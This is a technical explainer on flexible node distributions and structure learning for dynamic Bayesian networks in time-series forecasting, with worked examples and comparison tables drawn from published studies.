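A kernel node drops both the linearity and normality assumptions, but it has to store every past case, and it runs short of similar cases as the number of parents grows. Some other distributions drop only linearity, letting the mean depend on the parents in a nonlinear way. Others only let each variable's own distribution be non-normal. A few drop both assumptions and summarize the past cases with a small number of components.

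### Gaussian processes

As before, the child equals an average m(parents) plus an error. A Gaussian process node treats the whole curve m as unknown and starts from a probability distribution over curves, in which the heights of the curve at any finite set of parent values are jointly normal. *Gaussian Process Networks* (Friedman and Nachman, 2013; first published in 2000) builds Bayesian networks from such nodes.

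The modeller chooses a covariance function, which fixes how closely the curve's heights at two parent values u and u′ go together. A common choice is

C(u, u′) = θ exp(−(u − u′)² / 2λ²)

plus a noise variance σ² when u and u′ belong to the same case. The amplitude θ sets how far the curve strays from its average, and the length scale λ sets how far the parent must move before the curve changes much. With several parents, each gets its own length scale, and a parent with a very long one hardly matters.

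Everything is jointly normal, so the forecast comes from the same conditioning rule that gave the temperature from the demand. Let C be the matrix of covariances among the stored cases, y the list of their child values and k the list of covariances between the present parent value and the stored ones. The forecast is normal with

mean kᵀC⁻¹y and variance θ + σ² − kᵀC⁻¹k

Suppose a Gaussian process with θ = 4, λ = 1 and σ = 0.5 uses the same three stored transitions, −1 to 2, 0 to 0 and 1 to 2. From a present value of 0.9, it gives the stored next values weights of −0.05, 0.18 and 0.84. Its forecast has mean 1.58 and standard deviation 0.68, compared with 1.66 and 0.90 for the kernel estimate. From a present value of 3, far outside the record, its forecast has mean 0.49 and standard deviation 2.04, whereas the kernel forecast had a standard deviation of only 0.5. Where data are missing, a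 Gaussian process forecast widens and its mean moves back toward the average that the modeller assumed, here zero.

A Gaussian process node doesn't fix the curve's shape, but it assumes normal errors around the curve, so its forecast always has one symmetric peak. It can't produce the second peak at 0 that the kernel forecast from 0.9 had. Friedman and Nachman acknowledge this limit. For the smelter that either runs or stands idle, the node would centre a wide bell curve between the two outcomes.

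What attracted them was that a Gaussian process has a formula for the probability of the whole data set with the curve averaged out:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ log |C| − (N/2) log 2π

where |C| is the determinant of C. The formula lets a program compare sets of parents directly, while kernel nodes need cross-validation. Finding the best θ, λ and σ took 10 to 20 steps, but each step inverts a matrix with N rows and columns, which takes work proportional to N³. Ten times as much data means a thousand times as much work per step.

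Friedman and Nachman's results on real data were mixed. On measurements of abalone shells, Gaussian process networks trained on 200 cases had an average test log-likelihood of 13.1, against 10.5 for linear Gaussian networks and −34.1 for kernel networks. On the Boston neighbourhoods, the linear network beat the Gaussian process at every training size. With only ten Boston cases, the Gaussian process scored −28,105, presumably because ten cases are too few to estimate the noise variance. The linear network also beat the Gaussian process on glass samples at every size except the largest, 150, although Friedman and Nachman describe the Gaussian process as doing well on the glass data.

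Two later designs keep the normal errors and change the curve. Weng and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Semi-parametric Expert Bayesian Network Learning with Gaussian Processes and Horseshoe Priors*, start from an expert's linear equation and add one Gaussian process curve per parent:

child = b + Σⱼ wⱼ parentⱼ + Σⱼ fⱼ(parentⱼ) + error

A prior that pulls most curves to zero removes unneeded curves. On simulated networks with 500 training cases, this model found the arcs and predicted new cases better than semiparametric networks with kernel nodes. The simulated relations were straight lines plus cosine curves with normal noise, which is the form the model assumes, so the comparison favoured it. Because each curve depends on a single parent, the node can't represent interactions, such as wind raising heating demand only on cold days.

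*Bayesian Inference in Nonparametric Dynamic State-Space Models* (Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) uses Gaussian processes for both equations of a state-space model, yₜ = f(t, xₜ) + εₜ and xₜ = g(t, xₜ₋₁) + ηₜ. Both functions take time as an input, so they can change, which relaxes the assumption that node distributions stay the same throughout the series. In a real series that earlier analysts had treated as linear, linearity looked questionable only toward the end.

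### Copulas

A copula network lets each variable have any distribution but still assumes that the dependence between variables belongs to a chosen family. Replacing each value x of a continuous variable with F(x), the probability that the variable is at most x, gives values spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution was. A copula is a joint distribution of variables transformed in this way, so it describes only how they depend on each other. Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution can be split into a copula and the separate distributions of the variables. Conversely, combining any copula with any separate distributions gives a valid joint distribution.

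For a child y with one parent x, the node distribution is

f(y | x) = c(F(y), F(x)) f(y)

where c is the density of the copula. With several parents, one also divides by the copula density of the parents alone. Elidan (2010), in *Copula Bayesian Networks*, attached a small copula of this kind to each node with parents.

To fit the model, the program first estimates each variable's own distribution, for instance with a one-dimensional kernel estimate, and then fits each local copula with those distributions held fixed. One-dimensional estimates need little data. Elidan (2012), in *Inference-less Density Estimation using Copula Bayesian Networks*, found that 5% of the values in two real data sets were enough to give reasonable estimates.

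The most common choice is the normal copula. It converts each value into a normal score, the point on a standard bell curve with the same cumulative probability, and assumes the scores are jointly normal. Suppose a series of waiting times follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the scores of successive values have a correlation of 0.8. Today's value is 5, which has a score of 2.47. Tomorrow's score is then normal with mean 0.8 × 2.47 = 1.98 and standard deviation 0.6. Converting back to waiting times gives a median of 3.7 and a 90% interval from 1.8 to 6.5. The interval extends further above the median than below it, as it should for waiting times, and no forecast can go below zero.

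A normal copula is therefore equivalent to a linear Gaussian network on the scores. On the original scale the relation can be curved, but it must either always rise or always fall. In the series xₜ₊₁ = 1 − 2xₜ², the scores of successive values have zero correlation, so a normal copula forecasts the same U-shaped long-run distribution every day, as the bootstrap did.

Elidan's experiments also gave every pair of variables within a local copula the same correlation, so a child depended equally on each parent. The local copulas do not always combine into a valid joint copula, although Elidan writes that they do, so a variable may not keep the distribution fitted to it. For example, suppose a child has two parents with no arc between them, all three variables are fitted as standard normal, and the local copula has a correlation of 0.5. The network makes the parents independent, although the local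 copula assumes that they are correlated, so the child's variance is 0.89 instead of 1. The network is still a proper distribution, but the child no longer has exactly the distribution estimated in the first fitting step.

### The "non-parametric Bayesian network" of risk analysis

Risk analysts use copula networks that they call "non-parametric", a name that can mislead forecasters. Hanea, Kurowicka and Cooke (2006), in *Hybrid Method for Quantifying and Analyzing Bayesian Belief Nets*, use the term because a node can have any continuous distribution with an invertible cumulative distribution function and they assume no joint distribution in advance. Each arc has a rank correlation, and some of these correlations are conditional on other parents.

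Hanea and colleagues' method suits problems with little data. If a child and its seven parents have three possible values each, a probability table needs 6,561 entries. Their method needs only the child's own distribution and seven correlations. Experts can supply the correlations by answering questions such as how likely A is to exceed its median if B exceeds its own. Under a normal copula, an answer of 70% corresponds to a correlation of sin(0.2π) = 0.59 between the normal scores.

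The general method allows other copulas, but then each simulated sample can require several numerical integrals, and Hanea and colleagues warn that a large model might run for days. With the normal copula, conditioning has a formula. According to *Vines and Continuous Non-parametric Bayesian Belief Nets with Emphasis on Model Learning*, restricting the networks to this copula allows them to handle several hundred variables. *Non-parametric Bayesian Networks*, a set of teaching notes from the Dutch university TU Delft, defines the network as one whose arcs carry normal copulas.

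In such a network, only the distributions of single variables are free of the normality assumption. The dependence between variables is still normal, so it fades in the extremes. If two variables have scores with a correlation of 0.5 and one exceeds its one-in-100 level, the other does so too with a probability of about 13%. At the one-in-1,000 level the probability is about 5%, and it keeps falling toward zero at more extreme levels. If severe cold snaps and severe lulls in the wind tend to coincide, the forecast would understate a grid operator's risk of facing both at once.

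The correlations in a normal copula also have to be constant. Hanea and colleagues describe a case in which two variables move together when a third is low and in opposite directions when it is high. They set this case aside because allowing for it would make sampling and questioning experts much harder.

### Densities that integrate exactly

For most flexible densities, the integral over tomorrow's unknown temperature has no formula. Some researchers therefore chose densities that are always easy to integrate. They split each variable's range into intervals and represent the density in each one with a sum of exponential functions or a polynomial. Serafín Moral, Rafael Rumí and Antonio Salmerón proposed the exponential version, mixtures of truncated exponentials, in 2001. Mixtures of polynomials followed, and then truncated basis functions, which include both.

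Multiplying, adding or integrating polynomials gives polynomials, so the calculation never leaves the family. For example, rescale temperature t and demand d to run from 0 to 1, and let

f(t) = 2t and f(d | t) = 1 + (2d − 1)(2t − 1)

Integrating the product over t gives the density of demand, 2/3 + 2d/3. A program can do the same algebra for every node in a network.

With enough intervals, such a node can follow any continuous curve and any shape of error, so it assumes neither linear relations nor normal errors. Alejandre and colleagues nevertheless class these models as parametric. The models' main drawback is that the number of terms can grow quickly. Multiplying a density with three terms by one with four can produce twelve, and a long chain of nodes repeats this at every step. Truncation also affects forecasts, because the density is exactly zero outside the outermost interval. A record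 cold day would get a log score of minus infinity unless the modeller leaves room for it.

### Neural networks at a node

Mixing several linear Gaussian equations is a simple way to drop normality. Friedman and Nachman describe a node of the form

p(y | x) = Σⱼ wⱼ φ(y; aⱼ + bⱼx, sⱼ)

A mixture of linear regressions can produce a forecast with several peaks. But if component j has mean aⱼ + bⱼx and a constant weight wⱼ, the mean of the forecast is Σwⱼaⱼ + (Σwⱼbⱼ)x, which is still linear in x. For the mean to curve, the weights have to change with the parents or the component means have to be nonlinear.

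A mixture density network, which Christopher Bishop introduced in 1994, does both. A neural network takes the parents as input and produces the weights, means and standard deviations of the components:

p(y | x) = Σⱼ wⱼ(x) φ(y; mⱼ(x), sⱼ(x))

Training adjusts the network in small steps to raise the average log density of the training data. Maximum likelihood can shrink a component onto a single training case, just as it shrinks a kernel bandwidth to zero, so the standard deviations need a lower bound.

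A normalising flow starts from a single standard normal variable z and stretches it. The child is y = g(z, x), where g rises with z and a neural network sets its shape from the parents. The density follows from the change-of-variable rule:

p(y | x) = φ(z) / g′(z), where z solves y = g(z, x)

with φ the standard normal density and g′ the slope of g with respect to z. For the smelter, g could stay near 42 gigawatts for most negative values of z, climb steeply around zero and stay near 50 for most positive ones. Few draws would land in between, so the forecast would have two peaks. The normal copula also stretches a normal variable, but it uses the same stretch for a variable whatever its parents are.

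Both kinds of neural node drop the assumptions of linearity and normality. Evaluating one takes a single pass through the network, and the time does not depend on the length of the record. But the modeler has to choose the size of the network and when to stop training, and the fit may stop at a poor local optimum. A neural node with thousands of parameters would be a poor choice for a series as short as the 114 counts of trapped lynx.

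### Dirichlet process mixtures

A Dirichlet process mixture is a weighted sum of bumps, like a kernel estimate, but similar cases share a bump. The data influence how many bumps there are. The construction begins with the weights, which statisticians picture as pieces of a stick of length 1. Break off a random fraction V₁ of the stick, then a fraction V₂ of what remains, and so on without end. The length of the k-th piece is

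πₖ = Vₖ (1 − V₁)(1 − V₂) … (1 − Vₖ₋₁)

If the first three fractions are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.14, which leaves 0.06 for all later components. Each fraction comes from a beta distribution with mean 1/(1 + α). A small α puts nearly all the weight on the first few components, while a large α spreads it thinly over many. Each component also has its own mean and covariance matrix, drawn from a base distribution that the modeller chooses.

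Averaging over all possible sticks gives a rule for how cases are grouped. After N cases, the next one joins an existing group of n cases with probability n/(N + α) and starts a new group with probability α/(N + α). The number of groups grows with the data, as it should in a nonparametric model, but very slowly. With α = 1, the expected number is about 7.5 after 1,000 cases and 12 after 100,000.

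The rule gives only the starting odds, which are then multiplied by the density of the case under each group. Suppose that α = 1 and that two groups hold 6 and 4 cases. The odds that the next case belongs to the first group, the second group or a new one start at 6 : 4 : 1. If the case has a density of 0.01 under the first group, 0.3 under the second and 0.05 under a new one, the odds become 0.06 : 1.2 : 0.05, so the case belongs to the second group with a probability of 92%.

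Nobody observes the true grouping of the cases, so an exact forecast would have to average over every possible one. Ten cases can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and twenty in about 52 trillion. Randomly sampling groupings (Markov chain Monte Carlo) approximates the average well but slowly. Assigning each case to a group only once is fast, but the result depends on the order of the cases.

Alejandre and colleagues chose variational inference as a compromise. In the basic version, they cap the number of components at 20 and look for the best approximation in which component memberships, weights and shapes are independent of one another. The program computes each case's probability of belonging to each component, uses those probabilities to update the weights, means and covariances, and repeats both steps until little changes.

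The mean and covariance of each component remain uncertain, especially when the component has few cases. Averaging a normal distribution over that uncertainty gives a Student t distribution, so the fitted joint density of the child and its parents is a mixture of t densities.

To get the node distribution, one divides this joint density by the density of the parents, as with kernels. With one parent x, let component k have its centre at mₖ for the child and cₖ for the parent, and let its scale matrix have the blocks aₖ, bₖ and Cₖ, in the same positions as in the bandwidth matrix. Let νₖ be its degrees of freedom and τ its t density for the parent alone. The result is again a mixture of t distributions, in which component k has

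- weight proportional to πₖ τ(x; cₖ, Cₖ, νₖ);
- centre mₖ + (bₖ/Cₖ)(x − cₖ);
- squared scale (aₖ − bₖ²/Cₖ)(νₖ + δₖ²)/(νₖ + 1), where δₖ² = (x − cₖ)²/Cₖ;
- νₖ + 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose component A has weight 0.6, is centred at a parent value of 0 and a child value of 2, and has a slope b/C of 1. Component B has weight 0.4, is centred at a parent value of 3 and a child value of 8, and has a slope of −1. Both have C = 1, 10 degrees of freedom and a squared scale of 1 around their lines before the last adjustment. If the parent is 1, A gets a weight of 0.85 and is centred at 3, while B gets 0.15 and is centred at 10. Each component's centre follows a straight line, but the mean of the forecast bends because the weights shift from A to B as the parent rises. The forecast also has two peaks, so the node requires neither linear relations nor normal errors.

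Each component's squared scale includes δₖ², the parent's squared distance from the component's centre, so the component widens as the parent moves away. If the parent is 10, B gets 95% of the weight and its scale rises from 1.1 to 2.3.

DeYoreo and Kottas (2016), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Markovian Model for Nonstationary Time Series*, applied the same idea to a single series, with the previous value as the parent and normal components instead of t ones. They contrast it with threshold autoregression because the mixture applies several lines at once, with changing probabilities. They sampled the groupings by Markov chain Monte Carlo and illustrated the model on waiting times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. In their simulations, the model recovered difficult transition densities.

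### The October 2026 study

In October 2026 Alejandre and colleagues put Dirichlet process nodes into semiparametric networks and compared them with five earlier methods: kernel nodes with the normal rule, kernel nodes with unbiased cross-validation, two versions of normal-copula networks and a partly linear regression model. Gaussian process networks were too slow to include. Following the earlier bandwidth study, they used networks of 5, 10 and 15 variables in smooth, medium and rough versions, and added a fourth version without linear Gaussian nodes. They tested each network at five training sizes from 200 to 100,000 observations and drew 50 training sets for each of the 60 settings. They gave every method the correct arcs.

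The error is again the difference in log-likelihood from the true network, here measured on 10,000 new cases. One of the three versions of the new method had the lowest median error in 59 of the 60 settings, always by a statistically significant margin. In the other setting, the medium network of 5 variables with 200 observations, kernel nodes with cross-validation had the lowest median error. The table gives the median error per new case, in nats, for two of the twelve networks. The adaptive version can add and merge components as it processes the data in batches.

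| Network | Observations | Mixture, up to 20 components | Mixture, adaptive | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nodes, medium | 200 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| | 10,000 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
| | 100,000 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 15 nodes, medium | 200 | 17.7 | 17.9 | 25.7 |
| | 10,000 | 12.7 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| | 100,000 | 11.4 | 11.1 | 19.4 |

The version capped at 20 components was usually best with little data, and the adaptive version with more. In the smaller network, the capped version improved little after 10,000 observations, probably because 20 components were then too few.

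The method with the lowest error can still be inaccurate. In the medium network of 15 variables, an error of 11 nats is a factor of about 60,000 in density, and 500 times as much data reduced the error by only about a third. The simulations also suited the new method, because many of the true distributions were mixtures of normal distributions.

On 12 real data sets, where the arcs also had to be learned, the results were less one-sided. The mixtures beat the normal rule on 11, and the methods performed about equally on the other. However, kernel nodes with cross-validation beat the mixtures on four, all with fewer than 6,000 observations.

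The new nodes are much faster to evaluate but much slower to fit than the simplest kernel nodes. These are the average times in seconds for the 15-variable networks. The evaluation times cover all 10,000 new cases.

| Method | Fitting, 200 observations | Fitting, 100,000 observations | Evaluating, 200 observations | Evaluating, 100,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, normal rule | 0.005 | 0.02 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
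| Kernel, cross-validation | 0.5 | 4,700 | 1.9 | 20.4 |
| Mixture, up to 20 components | 0.07 | 28 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Mixture, adaptive | 4.3 | 601 | 0.013 | 0.012 |

Alejandre and colleagues put the gain in evaluation speed at 100 to 1,000 times and attribute it to the small number of components, but that explains only part of it. The kernel network with the normal rule needed 1.9 seconds with only 200 bumps per node, and less than twice that with 100,000. Most of its time was evidently fixed software overhead, so a better kernel program might remove much of the difference for small records. Fitting with at most 20 components took 14 times as long as the normal rule for 200 observations. For 100,000 observations, it took more than 1,000 times as long as the normal rule but was still about 165 times faster than cross-validation.

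The main limitation for forecasting is that all the simulated rows were independent draws, so no method predicted a later value from an earlier one. The test on the metro-train readings again trained the networks partly on readings later than those it tested them on. Alejandre and colleagues leave time-sliced data for future work. The study is therefore evidence that these nodes fit densities better, but their forecasts still need testing.

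### The node types side by side

In the table, N is the number of past cases. The costs are for one node with a few parents.

| Node distribution | Relation to the parents | Errors | Training cost | Prediction cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian | Straight line | Normal, constant width | Very low | Very low |
| Gaussian process | Any smooth curve | Usually normal | High, N³ per step | Grows with N |
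| Normal copula | Only rising or only falling in each parent | Shape follows from each variable's own distribution | Low | Grows with N if the single-variable distributions are kernel estimates |
| Truncated exponentials or polynomials | Any curve, in pieces | Any shape within a fixed range | Moderate, rises with the number of pieces | Low for one node, but terms multiply across the network |
| Mixture density network | Any curve | Any shape, including several peaks | High, many passes over the data | Low, independent of N |
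| Normalising flow | Any curve | Any shape, including several peaks | High, many passes over the data | Low, independent of N |
| Kernel, normal rule | Any curve | Any shape, often too smooth | Very low | Grows with N |
| Kernel, cross-validation | Any curve | Any shape | Very high, roughly N² per step | Grows with N |
| Dirichlet process mixture | Any curve, as a blend of lines | Any shape, including several peaks | Moderate to high | Low, depends on the number of components |

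## How is the network learned from a time series, and how much data does that take?

In most of the comparisons so far, the researchers gave every method the correct arcs. A forecaster with a new series has to work out from the data which variables, at which lags, are the parents of each node, and whether the node needs a linear equation or something more flexible. Statisticians call this structure learning.

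### Rows of present and past values

The usual first step is to turn the series into a table. For a network of order 1, a two-year daily record of temperature and demand (730 days) gives 729 rows and four columns, which hold yesterday's and today's values of both variables. For order 7, it gives 723 rows and 16 columns. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) describes the same construction for a single series. Several series of the same kind can share one table. In *LUME-DBN* (Pirola, Stella and Grzegorczyk, 2025), a network for intensive-care records, N patients followed for T steps give N × T rows.

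A program can then treat each row as one case and learn the arcs much as it would for an ordinary Bayesian network. Friedman, Murphy and Russell (2013) showed this in *Learning the Structure of Dynamic Probabilistic Networks*, first published in 1998. The only new rule is that the columns for the past never receive arcs. The first slice of the network needs its own distribution, and a single long series contains only one example of that slice, but this hardly affects forecasts made years later.

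Time order makes the search easier. Ten variables with no time order can form more than 4 × 10¹⁸ different graphs without cycles. If ten variables depend only on their values one step earlier, no cycle is possible, and Pirola and colleagues note that the problem splits into a separate regression for each variable. Each variable then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of parents, or 10,240 in all. The search quickly becomes large again as lags are added. With seven lags of ten variables, each node has 70 candidate parents and about 10²¹ possible sets. Pirola and colleagues allowed at most five parents per node, which would reduce that to about 13 million.

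Every row of the table counts as an example of one transition rule that holds for the whole record. *Interpreting Time-Varying Dynamic Bayesian Networks for Earth Climate Modelling* (Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza) describes two kinds of network that relax this assumption. Non-stationary networks switch between several rules, and time-varying networks fit a separate rule for every time step. To fit each rule, a time-varying network also uses the other steps, giving more weight to the nearer ones.

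Valero-Leal and colleagues tested time-varying networks on twenty years of European temperatures. When the steps were the twelve months of the year, a very narrow weighting, which in effect gave each month its own rule, had a mean squared error of 0.11, against 0.91 when all months counted almost equally. When the steps were the 31 days of March, equal weights did slightly better, with 0.94 against 1.01. The link between neighbouring months evidently changes over the year, while the link between neighbouring days barely changes within March, so pooling the days helps. These networks let the rule change over time, but they still assume linear relations and normal errors.

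### Scoring a candidate network

One way to find the arcs is to search for the candidate network with the best score. One such score, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), is the log-likelihood of the training data minus a penalty of ½ log N for each parameter, where N is the number of rows. The penalty is needed because an extra arc almost always raises the log-likelihood, even if the new parent is irrelevant. With 729 rows, the penalty is 3.3 nats per parameter. An extra parent adds one parameter to the linear demand equation, so it must raise the total log-likelihood by at least 3.3 nats to be added. In a table with ten bands per variable, a third parent adds 8,100 free parameters and a penalty of about 26,700 nats. No parent could raise the log-likelihood that much, since even a forecast that was right every day would gain at most 1,679 nats over one that gave all ten bands equal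 probability.

Hill-climbing is the standard way to search. The program starts from some graph and tries every change that adds, removes or reverses one arc. It makes the change that improves the score most, and repeats this until no change helps. The log-likelihood and the BIC are sums with one term per node, so changing one node's parents changes only that node's term. For n variables, Atienza and colleagues count n(n + 1) score calculations at the start but only n or 2n after each step.

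BIC doesn't work for kernel nodes. The number of parameters has no clear meaning, since the node stores every past case, and each stored row's own bump inflates the training score, as it did in the choice of bandwidth. For 1,000 rows of independent normal variables and a normal-rule bandwidth, a row's own bump typically supplies about 0.5% of the estimated density at that row with one variable, about 31% with five, and about 95% with ten. Adding parents would therefore make a kernel node look better on its training data even if they had nothing to do with the child.

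Atienza and colleagues replaced BIC with a cross-validated log-likelihood. The program divides the rows into k groups, called folds. It fits the network k times, each time leaving out one fold, and adds up the log density of the left-out rows:

S = Σₘ log f(rows in fold m | network fitted to all other folds)

This score avoids both problems with BIC. It is still a sum over nodes, provided that the folds stay the same throughout the search.

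If the folds stay fixed, a long search may find arcs that suit only that particular division of the rows. Atienza and colleagues therefore set some rows aside before the search begins. After each step, the program refits the network to all the remaining rows and scores it on the reserved ones. When that score hasn't improved for a chosen number of steps, called the patience, the program stops and returns the best network so far. During those steps it cannot undo its recent changes, which helps it get past a local optimum.

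They also added a fourth kind of change, which switches a node between a linear equation and a kernel estimate, so the search can choose the arcs and the node types together. Switching a node affects only that node's term in the score. Alejandre and colleagues kept the score and the node switching in their 2026 study of mixture nodes.

The score takes a lot of computation for kernel nodes. With 10,000 rows and ten folds, scoring one node once compares each row with 9,000 others, for a total of 90 million kernel evaluations. Doubling the number of rows quadruples the work for a kernel node but only doubles it for a linear node.

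### Folds that leak

The cross-validated score assumes that the left-out rows are independent of the rest, but rows from a time series usually aren't. With 729 daily rows in ten random folds, about 81% of the rows have both neighbouring days in the training data when they are left out. This matters when the network lacks some slowly changing influence, such as a strike that lowers demand for two weeks, because the errors on neighbouring days are then similar. If the errors follow an AR(1) model with weight 0.9, subtracting the average of the errors on either side of a left-out day removes about 90% of the variance of that day's error.

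A kernel node can roughly copy the values of neighbouring days, because those days often have similar parent values and so get large weights. It will look much more accurate than it would be next month, when it has no neighbouring days to copy. Cerqueira and colleagues cite earlier work in which cross-validation chose kernel bandwidths badly for correlated data. The normal rule sets the bandwidth without cross-validation, but a leak from neighbouring days could still favour kernel nodes and slowly changing parents that the forecast doesn't need.

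The size of the effect depends on the data. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) cites a wind-speed study that found a 20.5% accuracy gap between a suitable and an unsuitable division into folds. *lassopack* (2019) cites a proof that random folds remain valid for a purely autoregressive model if its errors are uncorrelated. The neighbours of a left-out row then carry no information about its error. This condition is hard to guarantee during a search, because most of the candidate networks the program scores will lack an important parent.

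Blocked folds keep neighbouring rows together. The 729 rows would form ten blocks of about 73 consecutive days, and only the days at the ends of the left-out block would have a neighbour in the training data. A refinement also drops the training rows nearest the left-out block. Dropping a week on each side removes at most 14 of the 656 training rows, while doing the same around every left-out row in random folds would remove about 77% of them.

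Blocked folds still use later data to predict earlier data, which a forecaster can never do. Cerqueira and colleagues compared ways of estimating a model's future error and found that cross-validation worked well on artificial series whose behaviour stayed the same over time. On 62 real series, however, the most accurate estimates came from methods that always tested on data later than the training data. For a dynamic network, it would be sensible to use blocked folds for the score and the last part of the record for the stopping rule. Atienza and colleagues chose the reserved rows at random, which was reasonable because they treated the rows as independent and left dynamic versions of their networks for future work.

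### Search by independence tests

Another approach tests whether each pair of variables is still related once other variables are known, instead of scoring whole networks. The best-known method of this kind, the PC algorithm, starts with a link between every pair and removes a link if it finds a set of other variables given which the two are independent. In the temperature and demand network, it removes the link between yesterday's temperature and today's demand because the two are independent once today's temperature and yesterday's demand are known.

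The next step is to find the directions of the arcs. Suppose that A and B are both linked to C but not to each other. If the set that made A and B independent did not include C, both arcs must point to C. This step is unnecessary for lagged arcs, because time gives their direction.

The learned network depends on the test of independence. The usual choice is partial correlation, the correlation between two variables after removing the linear effects of the others. It is the right test if all the variables are jointly normal, but it can miss nonlinear links completely. For example, it would find no arc in the series xₜ₊₁ = 1 − 2xₜ², however long the record, because successive values are uncorrelated.

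Atienza and colleagues therefore also used the randomized conditional correlation test, RCoT. It transforms the variables with many random cosine waves, which approximates a kernel method, and tests for correlation between the transformed values. A cosine wave has the same value at x and −x, so it can detect a dependence on x² that plain correlation misses. Another nonlinear test, based on nearest neighbours, was too slow for the number of tests the PC algorithm needs.

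The PC algorithm finds arcs but doesn't choose node types. With thousands of rows, testing the residuals of each linear equation for normality is a poor way to choose them, because the tests reject normality for deviations too small to matter. Atienza and colleagues instead kept the arcs and chose the types by running hill-climbing with only the switching move.

*Comments on: Hybrid Semiparametric Bayesian Networks* (Scutari, 2022) responds to the group's next paper, which added discrete variables. It explains why we can't simply build an independence test from the cross-validated likelihood. A likelihood-ratio test needs the number of extra parameters in the larger model, and that number is unclear for kernel nodes. The same problem rules out BIC.

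Other programs avoid both step-by-step search and independence tests. *NTS-NOTEARS* (2021) trains a neural network on lagged and current values, with a constraint that rules out cycles, and takes the arcs from the weights of the network's first layer. It doesn't assume linear relations, and it lets the user supply prior knowledge, for example that demand doesn't affect the weather.

### Which way a contemporaneous arc points

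Time cannot settle the direction of an arc within a slice. If all nodes are linear Gaussian, the data often can't either. The network with an arc from today's temperature to today's demand has an equally good rival in which demand affects the weather:

Tₜ = 20.5 + 0.4 Tₜ₋₁ + 0.6 Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ + error

With normal errors, this equation and the matching one for demand give exactly the same joint distribution as the original network.

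If the errors are not normal, the data can determine the direction of a link. Let x and e each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and let y = x + e. A regression of y on x has slope 1 and leaves the residual e, which is independent of x. A regression of x on y has slope 0.5 and leaves the residual x − y/2, which is 0 when y is 2 or −2 and either +1 or −1 when y is 0. This residual is uncorrelated with y but not independent of it, so x → y is the only direction that fits a linear equation with an independent error. If x and e were normal, both residuals would be independent of the predictor, and the data would fit either direction equally well.

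The linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM) applies this idea to any number of variables. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) lists its assumptions as linear relations, no cycles, independent non-normal errors and no unobserved common causes. One version, DirectLiNGAM, orders the variables by comparing how independent they are of one another's regression residuals. It places one variable first, removes its effect from the others and repeats the comparison.

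VAR-LiNGAM extends LiNGAM to time series by fitting a vector autoregression and then applying LiNGAM to its errors. Suppose the errors u and v in the temperature and demand network are independent but not normal.

1. Least squares gives the VAR from the earlier example: Tₜ = 1 + 0.8 Tₜ₋₁ + u and Dₜ = 19.5 + 0.6 Dₜ₋₁ − 0.4 Tₜ₋₁ + (v − 0.5u).
2. LiNGAM compares the two errors. Regressing the demand error on the temperature error has slope −0.5 and leaves v, which is independent of u. The reverse regression leaves a dependent residual, so the arc runs from temperature to demand.
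3. The program corrects the lagged weights for the new arc. Replacing u with Tₜ − 1 − 0.8 Tₜ₋₁ gives Dₜ = 20 + 0.6 Dₜ₋₁ − 0.5 Tₜ + v.

The weight of −0.4 on yesterday's temperature has disappeared. Anyone who read the VAR weights as arcs would have concluded that yesterday's temperature affects today's demand directly. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) also warns that ignoring contemporaneous effects can greatly change the lagged ones. Point forecasts don't depend on the direction, since the networks for both directions reduce to the same VAR. But the right direction can leave fewer arcs to estimate, as it does here.

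Unobserved common causes are probably the most serious weakness of LiNGAM for real series. *Contemporaneous Transmission Networks and Systemic Risk in European Banking* (2026) applies the method to European bank returns, where a single piece of economic news can move several banks' returns at once. *Bayesian estimation of possible causal direction in the presence of latent confounders* (2013) describes an extension that adds unobserved variables to the model. Another extension, TiMINo, allows nonlinear relations and still tests whether the errors are independent.

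Kernel nodes make direction harder to interpret. In a Gaussian network, reversing an arc whose direction the data can't determine leaves the fit unchanged. Scutari doubts that this holds with kernel nodes, and with the normal rule it doesn't. For two variables and 1,000 rows, the rule smooths a variable by about 0.25 standard deviations when it has no parents, but by about 0.32 when it is a parent in another node's estimate. Reversing the arc changes how much each variable is smoothed, so one direction will score higher for reasons unrelated to cause and effect.

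Scutari's strongest objection is that the hybrid networks don't allow a continuous variable to be the parent of a discrete one, so an arc could never run from temperature to whether the gas supply fails. Any arc between the two must run from the discrete variable to the continuous one, regardless of the real causes, and one wrong arc can lead to wrong directions for neighbouring arcs.

### What the 2021 experiments found

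Atienza and colleagues first tested semiparametric networks on five artificial variables. A is normally distributed, and B's distribution has two humps, centred at −2 and 2. C is the product of A and B plus noise, D is a linear function of C plus noise, and E is an S-shaped function of D plus noise. The true network has four arcs, with linear nodes for A and D and kernel nodes for the rest. The researchers learned networks from up to 10,000 rows and scored each on 1,000 new rows. A structural error in the table is an arc that has to be added, removed or reversed to get the true graph.

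| Training rows | Method | Structural errors | Wrong node types | Log score lost per row, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Hill-climbing | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| | PC, partial correlation | 3 | 2 | 1.05 |
| | PC, RCoT | 2 | 2 | 1.05 |
| 2,000 | Hill-climbing | 2 | 0 | 0.24 |
| | PC, partial correlation | 4 | 0 | 0.85 |
| | PC, RCoT | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | Hill-climbing | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| | PC, partial correlation | 4 | 0 | 0.83 |
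| | PC, RCoT | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

The partial correlation test did badly, and more data can't help it, because it detects only correlation and C is uncorrelated with both of its parents. When A is positive, C rises with B, and when A is negative, C falls with B, so the two effects cancel.

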